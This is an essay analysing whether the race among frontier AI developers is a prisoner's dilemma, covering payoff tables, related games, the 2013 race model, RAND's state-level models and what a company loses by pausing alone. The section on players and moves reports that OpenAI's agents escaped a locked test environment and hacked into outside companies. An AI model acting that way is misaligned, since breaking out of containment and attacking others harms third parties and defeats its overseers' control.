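# The case that frontier AI development is a prisoner's dilemma

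## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and how would AI development be one?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Philosophers and social scientists have used it to think about pollution, disarmament and the overuse of common land. Many people now apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models. They argue that each company does best by developing as fast as it can, even though all of them would prefer that everyone went slower.

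Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research organisation, ran an experiment in early 1950 with the game now called the prisoner's dilemma. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story behind the name to explain the game to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

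For an AI company, the equivalent of confessing is pressing ahead. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), puts the number of signatories at more than 1,300 by September. Axios' news report on the statement, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Whether that is right depends on what the companies can choose and what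 each outcome is worth to them.

### Players and moves

The simplest case has two companies. Each is a frontier developer, meaning that it trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Each can either race, advancing capabilities as fast as it can even when its safety work has not kept up, or show restraint, deliberately going slower than it could.

A company can hold back the development of its models or only their release, and it gives up very different things in each case. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose capabilities had grown so much that the company decided not to make it generally available. Anthropic held back the release but kept developing models. The announcements listed under its *Claude Mythos 5.2* include Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, each stronger in cybersecurity and biology, and each open only to a small set of vetted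 organisations. OpenAI held back development itself in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

The distinction also appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

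A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales but keeps its technical lead, while one that trains more slowly may lose that lead. Restraint in development is also harder for a rival to check, because outsiders see what a company releases but mostly cannot see what it is training. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. The longer the capabilities stay hidden, the harder it is for the firms to keep to a slow pace, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. In the table below, restraint means restraint in development.

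Real companies choose how fast to develop AI, rather than choosing between just two moves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked for what people in the industry now call pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. But two moves are enough to show the logic, and most versions of the argument use two.

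### The table

A payoff is a number that stands for how much a developer wants an outcome. It need not be money. If a company cares about the safety of the world as well as its revenue, its payoffs include both. Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters:

- T, for "temptation", is the payoff from racing against a restrained rival.
- R, for "reward", is the payoff when both hold back.
- P, for "punishment", is the payoff when both race.
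- S, for "sucker", is the payoff from holding back while the rival races.

A prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which T > R > P > S. T is a player's payoff for defecting while the other cooperates, R is the payoff when both cooperate, P is the payoff when both defect, and S is the payoff for cooperating while the other defects. This example uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell of the payoff table lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

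| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that gives a player more than the alternative whatever the other player does. The developer can choose it without predicting what its rival will do or knowing what its rival wants. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1.

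Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both developers show restraint, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. If only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by joining in. If both race, a developer that stops alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither stops. Yet both would prefer mutual restraint, which would give each of them 3.

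Talking beforehand does not help, at least if the developers play only once. Two chief executives could promise each other to hold back, but the promise would not change the payoffs in the table. In this example, trust even strengthens the incentive to race, because a developer gains 1 by racing if it expects its rival to race and 2 if it believes its rival's promise to hold back.

### The argument in numbered steps

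Applied to AI companies, the argument runs as follows.

1. Racing beats restraint against a restrained rival (T > R).
2. Racing beats restraint against a racing rival (P > S).
3. Every developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P).
4. Therefore restraint will last only under external enforcement, meaning monitoring and penalties applied by a body that is not itself a competitor, such as a government.

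The conclusion that no developer will slow down alone depends on the inequality P > S. Anthropic relied on this inequality in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risk. In the first version, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready in time. Its main reason for the change was a collective action problem, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the world could end up less safe, as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. So P > S can hold for a company that puts a high value on safety, provided it thinks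 its absence from the frontier would make matters worse.

T > R leads to a different conclusion, that an agreement would not hold even if every developer signed it. It is easy to confuse with P > S, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. A company's fear of being left behind is a reason to think that P > S, but it doesn't show what the company would do if it knew that all its rivals had paused.

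R > P means that developers would be better off if they all held back than if they all raced. This gives them a reason to want an enforcer, just as people who are all tempted to dodge a tax may still vote for it. If R were not greater than P, developers would do at least as well by all racing, and a government that slowed them down would be doing so for someone else's sake.

The conclusion that restraint needs external enforcement requires the three inequalities and a further assumption, that the developers choose only once or give too little weight to the future. If rivals face the choice repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can make restraint worth keeping without any outside authority. Amodei divides his proposals roughly as the numbered argument would. Anthropic commits on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which by itself doesn't slow development. He leaves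 limits on the rate of progress to coordination between companies, and he thinks some forms of it will require government support.

### What changes if one inequality is false

Rapoport's catalogue contains twelve symmetric games with two players and two moves. *Game theory in models of pedestrian room evacuation* (2013) explains that eight of them are trivial because both players prefer the same outcome. The other four are the prisoner's dilemma and three games that each differ from it by one reversed inequality.

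| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (T, R, P, S) | What it implies for agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Both want an agreement and both gain by breaking it, so it needs enforcement |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | An agreement holds once each is sure that the other will keep it |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | One developer will hold back even without an agreement; the quarrel is over which |
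| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Neither developer wants an agreement |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one results depends on how confident each developer is that the other will hold back. If the rival holds back with probability p, the numbers in the table give restraint an average payoff of 3p and racing an average payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if p is above one half. A developer that thinks its rival will probably race will therefore race too, even though it has no wish to exploit anyone.

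*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by someone who teaches philosophy, puts the AI race in this class if the danger of catastrophe is high enough. It concludes that a treaty would then, strictly speaking, need no enforcement, and that verification and assurance would be the hard part. By contrast, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

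The employees' statement of July 2026 is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Pressure against slowing down alone fits P > S, and a wish for everyone to slow down fits R > P, but both inequalities hold in both games. Only in a prisoner's dilemma is T > R, meaning that a developer would still race if it were certain that its rivals had stopped.

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and swerving is humiliating but crashing is worse. AI development would be like this if a general race were so dangerous that a developer would rather lose to a determined rival than race it. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) traces the trouble in chicken to "greed" and the trouble in the stag hunt to "fear". In the notation used here, greed is T > R and fear is P > S, and a prisoner's dilemma has both.

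Deadlock is the easiest of the three to mistake for a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is dominant in both games and so the players behave the same way. Even models built to study dangerous races can contain a deadlock. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development, and the payoffs of a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Two players who are always unsafe do better than two who are always safe, until the experimenters add a large enough risk of disaster at the end. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) describes the result of a deadlock as "the socially preferred outcome", which is true only if society consists of the players. Two companies in a deadlock may be content to race while everybody else bears part of the risk.

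### When the size of the payoffs matters

Whether racing dominates depends only on the order of the payoffs. Racing would dominate whether T, R, P and S were 500, 3, 1 and 0 or 3.01, 3, 1 and 0.99. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) keeps R, P and S at 3, 1 and 0 and varies T from 1 to 5, and the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma when T rises above R.

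In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the case for racing by changing its payoffs. They write mainly about states, but the argument has the same form for companies. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, which are 4, 3, 2 and 0 for T, R, P and S. They first lower P from 2 to 1, because a general race brings so many risks of catastrophe. The order of the payoffs stays the same, so racing still dominates. They then lower T from 4 to 3, because they doubt that a lead would bring lasting domination. T now equals R, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

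This is correct, but only barely. When T equals R, racing is never worse for a developer than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. A developer with even slight doubt about its rival would therefore still race. Trusting the rival gives a developer a reason to hold back only if T is below R.

The sizes of the payoffs do matter for penalties. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a regulator fines any developer that races. A fine of 1.5 lowers T to 3.5 and P to −0.5. A developer then does better to hold back if its rival races, but still does better to race if its rival holds back, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. Only a fine above 2, the difference between T and R, makes restraint dominant. If T were 500, the fine would have to exceed 497, although the order of the payoffs would be the same.

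The sizes of the payoffs matter in repeated play too. A developer weighs the one-time gain from cheating, T − R, against the loss of R − P in each later round if cooperation collapses. The sizes also determine whether steady mutual restraint is the best joint strategy for two developers. If T is 5 and S is 0, taking turns at racing would bring each an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 each gets from mutual restraint. If T is 7, the average rises to 3.5, so they would do better by alternating.

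### Unequal developers, and more than two

The two developers have had identical payoffs so far, but the argument doesn't require this. The inequalities only have to hold for each developer's own payoffs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that even this is more than the argument needs. Suppose a cautious developer has the stag-hunt payoffs 2, 3, 1 and 0, and would prefer to hold back if its rival did. The rival has the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and races whatever happens. The cautious developer knows this, so it must choose between 0 and 1, and it races too. Both get 1 when they could have had 3. The premise T > R therefore has to be true of only one developer, as long as the other knows it. Showing that some AI company sincerely wants to slow down does not by itself refute the argument.

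With more than two developers, the closest equivalent of the prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each developer does better by racing, however many of the others hold back, yet all of them prefer universal restraint to universal racing. But a developer's best choice can also depend on how many others hold back. If racing is better when few others hold back and restraint is better when most do, the game is a many-player stag hunt, and the task is to get enough developers to hold back together that restraint becomes the best choice for each. If restraint is better when few others hold back and racing is better when most do, the game is a many-player version of chicken, and some will hold back while others race.

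The philosopher Philip Pettit has drawn attention to cases in which one defector leaves the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated, as when everyone disarms except one. This is true of every two-player prisoner's dilemma, since S is lower than P, but with five developers it is a separate assumption. If a single racer brought much less danger than five, four developers that held back might lose their customers to the fifth and still prefer that to a race among all five. In that case a pact among the four would be worth having even without the fifth.

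## Where did the argument come from?

The argument is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published a version that described a "race to the bottom", in which rivals respond to each other's cuts in safety with cuts of their own. Other writers later introduced the term "prisoner's dilemma". The difference matters because a race to the bottom can also happen in a stag hunt, where developers would hold back if they could be sure the others would too.

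### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI. They assumed that this AI would be extremely powerful and that a team could get there sooner by skimping on safety. The journal *AI and Society* printed *Racing to the precipice* in 2016. The model works like this:

1. Each team has a capability c, which can lie anywhere between 0 and a number µ with equal probability.
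2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. µ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

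If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it also loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). Every team chooses this safety level in equilibrium, unless the formula gives more than 1, in which case they all choose total safety.

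With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is also one half. With five teams, it rises to four fifths. If the two teams minded a rival's success only half as much (e = 0.5), they would take full precautions and the risk would fall to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

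| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Only their own | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Everyone's | 2/3 | 5/6 | 5/12 |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the danger worse, a result that *Racing to the Precipice* calls surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* describes AI research in 2013 as close to the case of no knowledge, because organisations knew their own resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores for each new model, which probably moves them towards the case where all capabilities are public.

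More teams usually mean more danger. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues never call their model a prisoner's dilemma, and strictly it isn't one. The teams do lose by racing. With two teams and µ = 1, each has an expected payoff of 1/4, when it could have had 1/2 if both had taken full precautions. But no safety level is best whatever the other team does. A team does best with a level of about 0.82 if its rival is at total safety, and with one half if its rival is at one half. If teams could choose only between total safety and one half, the game would be a stag hunt, because a team that dropped to one half while its rival stayed at total safety would get 7/16 instead of 1/2. Full safety is unstable in the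 model because teams can make small cuts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium this way, each repeatedly reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

They also suggested ways out, such as building trust "between nations and groups", sharing discoveries and merging projects. Their "teams" could be companies, countries or university laboratories.

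### The prize for coming first

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a reason why so much might depend on finishing first. A developer whose AI was far ahead of all others could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites this claim and adds that an extreme advantage would be worrying even if it fell short of that. In the payoff table, such a prize raises T, because a developer that races alone might win permanently, and lowers S, because one that holds back alone might lose permanently. The prize gives no reason to think that R > P, which depends on how dangerous a general race would be.

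In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

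In the 2013 model, a company that kept this promise would have low enmity, and joining its rival would reduce the number of teams by one. But OpenAI could race as hard as it liked until the promise was triggered, and it said in the same Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. It would also have decided for itself whether a rival's values were good enough, so it would never have had to step aside for a competitor it thought reckless.

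OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* restated the clause as one about assisting other organisations instead of racing them. Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*, a new statement of the company's aims, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. That would be a joint slowdown, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had offered to drop out of the race.

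### Companies with a common problem

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, made companies the players. In their account, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it doesn't. Cooperating can slow a company down, because testing takes time and the company may have to delay or abandon a system. But this is a weaker demand than restraint in development, because companies would go on competing in research and would slow down only when responsible development required it.

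Askell and colleagues called the situation a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. The usual definition, which they took from the philosopher Jon Elster, requires that defecting be in each party's interest whatever the others do. They required only that it be in each company's interest given what it expects the others to do. Their version therefore covers stag hunts as well as prisoner's dilemmas. The term "prisoner's dilemma" appears only in their notes, once for the repeated game and once to say that a stag hunt is easier to solve.

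If p is the probability that a company gives to its rival's cooperating, then in the letters used here it should cooperate when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Askell and colleagues read five factors off this inequality, each of which makes cooperation likelier.

| Factor | What has to change |
|---|---|
| High trust | p goes up: the company is more confident that its rival will cooperate |
| Shared upside | R goes up: mutual cooperation is worth more |
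| Low exposure | S goes up: cooperating alone costs less |
| Low advantage | T goes down: exploiting a cooperative rival brings less |
| Shared downside | P goes down: mutual defection is worse for everyone |

Trust alone can't make cooperating the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting has the higher payoff however likely the other side is to cooperate. Askell and colleagues write that more trust strengthens the incentive to cooperate except in games such as chicken, but this overstates the effect of trust. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, more trust makes defecting more tempting. The effect of trust therefore depends on which game the companies are in, and Askell and colleagues said it was an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all.

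They explained why a prisoner's dilemma might arise in AI when it mostly doesn't in an industry like drugs, where being early is also very valuable. Regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for unsafe products. AI companies had few rules to follow, their customers could not easily judge how safe a system was, and much of the harm from an accident could fall on people who had never bought anything. Sudden progress would weaken these checks further, because a company might gain an enormous advantage before the market or the law could respond. It would also make the choice more like a single round than a repeated game, which would give companies less reason to cooperate.

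They were mostly more hopeful, though, than later users of the argument. They thought that one-round games make people too pessimistic, since real companies meet repeatedly and can respond to a betrayal. For the sake of analysis, they assumed that companies care only about profit, but they said they didn't believe this and warned that treating companies this way could be self-fulfilling. They saw self-regulation as one remedy. But their best example, the industry body that inspects American nuclear power plants, works with a government regulator that can impose penalties, and they noted that this may be why it has done better than a similar programme in the chemical industry.

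### A pause, or a race to the top

In March 2023, less than four months after the launch of ChatGPT, the argument reached a much larger public. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". WGBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that they wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly.

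The signatories asked for restraint in development, which nobody had asked of OpenAI in 2018. Their conditions also closely follow the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, although they did not use the name. They asked for everyone to stop, which makes sense if stopping alone would be useless. They asked for verification, which a promise needs in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Their demand for government action fits the prisoner's dilemma best, but it would also make sense if the companies simply didn't want to pause.

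Anthropic drew a different lesson from the same rivalry and hoped to put competition to good use. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* warned that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". But when Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that the policy might start a "race to the top" if other frontier developers adopted it as a standard. Once the policy's commitment to pause took effect, Anthropic could move to a more powerful model only by solving the safety problems, which would give it a commercial reason to solve them. An Anthropic colleague who introduced *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* hoped that countries would also build on each other's ideas.

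Such a race could also work through customers. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports Amodei's argument that the way the company competes in the market can start a race to the top. In its statement of company values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic says it wants developers to have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems, and that "the market agrees" about the importance of safety. If customers paid enough for caution, the careful developer would gain business from the careless one. That would raise R and S and lower T. If the effect were large enough, a developer would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, and the dilemma would disappear.

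Customers sometimes reward a company for its principles. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But that dispute was about what the government could do with a finished model, so it is weak evidence of whether customers would wait for a safer one. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* grants that competition fixes some problems, because users notice when a model is unreliable and complain, and the developer hurries to repair it. But a small chance that a future model will cause a catastrophe doesn't show up in daily use, and most of the people it threatens are not customers of the company creating the risk.

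When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. A race to the top needs other developers to follow, and Kaplan's reason was that they hadn't followed closely enough. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. On this view, the companies helped create the payoffs they now say they are responding to.

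### From companies to states

In 2024 the United States and China became the main players in the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever led in superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. He wrote that a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the technology that let an American-led coalition crush the Iraqi army in 1991, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly. Companies appear in the essay mainly as places from which China could steal algorithms and trained models.

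Aschenbrenner thought that a safety treaty would be "extremely unstable" around the arrival of superintelligence. Two governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what they could gain by breaking the treaty, and each would expect the other to know this. In the notation used here, T is far above R and P is far above S. He preferred a "healthy lead" for the democracies. They could use part of it for safety, for instance by delaying six months at a critical point. The 2013 model partly supports him, since a leader with a wider lead takes more precautions when everyone's capabilities are known. But in that model both teams can see the lead and neither can change it. If China responds to an American lead by trying harder, the democracies may never have extra time for safety.

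In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) started from similar assumptions and came to the opposite conclusion. They argued that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first, then a race would threaten war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. Each state would therefore want to cooperate as long as it could trust its rival to do the same. They called this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and explicitly denied that it was a prisoner's dilemma.

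The disagreement is about whether T is greater than R, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when it is. All three are researchers at RAND, where Flood and Dresher had run their experiment 75 years earlier. Their players are two countries, which a RAND newsletter identified as the United States and China. They left out individual firms' tactics and assumed that governments guide what firms do. They even described Armstrong and colleagues' model as being about countries' choices, although its players were unspecified teams.

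Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. The payoffs are then:

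- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

R is greater than P because when both countries accelerate, each loses c and nothing else changes. P is greater than S because, once its rival has accelerated, a country loses c whether or not it accelerates too, and accelerating improves its odds of being first. The remaining condition, T > R, holds when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, so the left-hand side is 2. If c is 1, then T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, which is a stag hunt.

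The paper's title overstates its conclusion. Abraham and colleagues found a prisoner's dilemma only where the advantage of being first outweighs the danger. Where the danger is greater, both countries can keep to the baseline pace if they agree on that assessment and can verify each other's actions. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round without AGI brings ordinary returns from AI, and if one country cheats, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and those returns are higher when both keep to the baseline, the threat of losing the higher returns can be enough to keep both countries to an agreement. The closer AGI seems, the less of these returns a country stands to lose by cheating, and the more the outcome depends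 on A, B, x and c again.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country can never make the world safer by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues list this as something future models could change. If a second racer added enough danger, a country might do better to let its rival race alone, and P > S would no longer hold.

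A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), again began with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and found that in the dominant equilibrium, each country sabotaged the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote mainly about states. The argument centred on companies again with the calls for pacing in 2026.

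Results about states don't carry over to companies unchanged. A company may suffer a smaller part of the harm from a catastrophe than a country would, and if it counts only that part, c is smaller and T > R is easier to satisfy. But two companies in the same country are subject to a government that could make racing unprofitable for both. No government has that power over the United States and China, so Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty are not by themselves reasons to doubt that a law could restrain companies.

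## What does a developer lose by holding back alone?

A developer that holds back while its rival races gets S. If it had raced too, it would have got P, so it loses P − S by holding back alone. The loss from a slowdown that all developers share is separate, because it lowers R. Commentators often confuse the two. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the stock market as a reason why companies might not slow down. AI shares fell in September 2026, just after the heads of several leading developers had called for a slower pace. But investors were reacting to the prospect that the whole industry would slow down, so the fall doesn't show what one company would lose by slowing down alone.

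### Customers and revenue

A developer that stops improving its models can lose customers as soon as a rival's models are better. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's filing to go public, calls this poor growth by Anthropic's standards and attributes it largely to a period when the company's models compared badly with its rivals'. Anthropic was not holding back, but its slower growth suggests that customers react within months when a developer falls behind for any reason. This is loose evidence, since Mowshowitz also mentions trouble over data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

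For a short pause, the loss is probably small. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, so it grew about 1.3 percent a week. If a two-week pause delayed all of this growth by two weeks, OpenAI would take in about 2.5 percent less in a quarter, or roughly $170 million, compared with an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter.

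A six-month pause would be far more expensive. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's revenue would be 28 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and Anthropic's, growing at 45 percent a quarter, would be 52 percent lower. These rough figures are too high if the company's existing models keep winning customers during the pause, and too low if customers leave for good.

### Investors and control

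Frontier developers commit to buying computing capacity long before they have the revenue to pay for it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing fast or investors and lenders keep supplying money, and a long pause would threaten both.

A pause of a few weeks would not exhaust Anthropic's funds. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. OpenAI is less able to absorb a loss, because its operating loss in the second quarter was almost twice its revenue. It therefore depends more on investors' opinion of it, and investors compare the two companies. According to press reports that Liu cites, some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than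 Anthropic's. Those results cover the months up to June, before OpenAI paused any training that summer, so the pauses cannot have caused the disappointment. Fortune (2026) reported strong competition for Anthropic's shares and weaker demand for OpenAI's. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion, while OpenAI's last valuation was $852 billion.

The companies were also competing to list their shares first. Anthropic filed its first papers in June, and analysts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) thought being first could be decisive, because investors might not want two such large offerings at once. Martin notes that Altman nevertheless said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

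Shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic race, however. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. If enough founders leave, the trust takes over. Investors who dislike a pause can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but they cannot vote the founders out. Anthropic's payoffs therefore depend unusually heavily on what a few people want. They could accept a lower share price for safety, as long as the company could still pay its bills.

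### Staff and influence

Researchers may prefer to work where the best models are, and where their shares are likely to gain the most. A company that fell behind could then lose the people it needed to catch up. This is plausible, but public evidence for it is thin, and some evidence points the other way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they joined, and says those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this. Most responsible practices also don't slow a company down, so people who join because of them might still leave during a long halt.

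Racing can also drive people away. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's head of alignment science echoed the warning.

Amodei also argues that a leading company has more influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. He thinks a company that is behind can still set an example, but with less force. For a company that cares about safety, this lowers S, because holding back would reduce its power to make other companies safer. Anthropic can point to some success. It committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. It is hard to say whether this happened because Anthropic was at the frontier.

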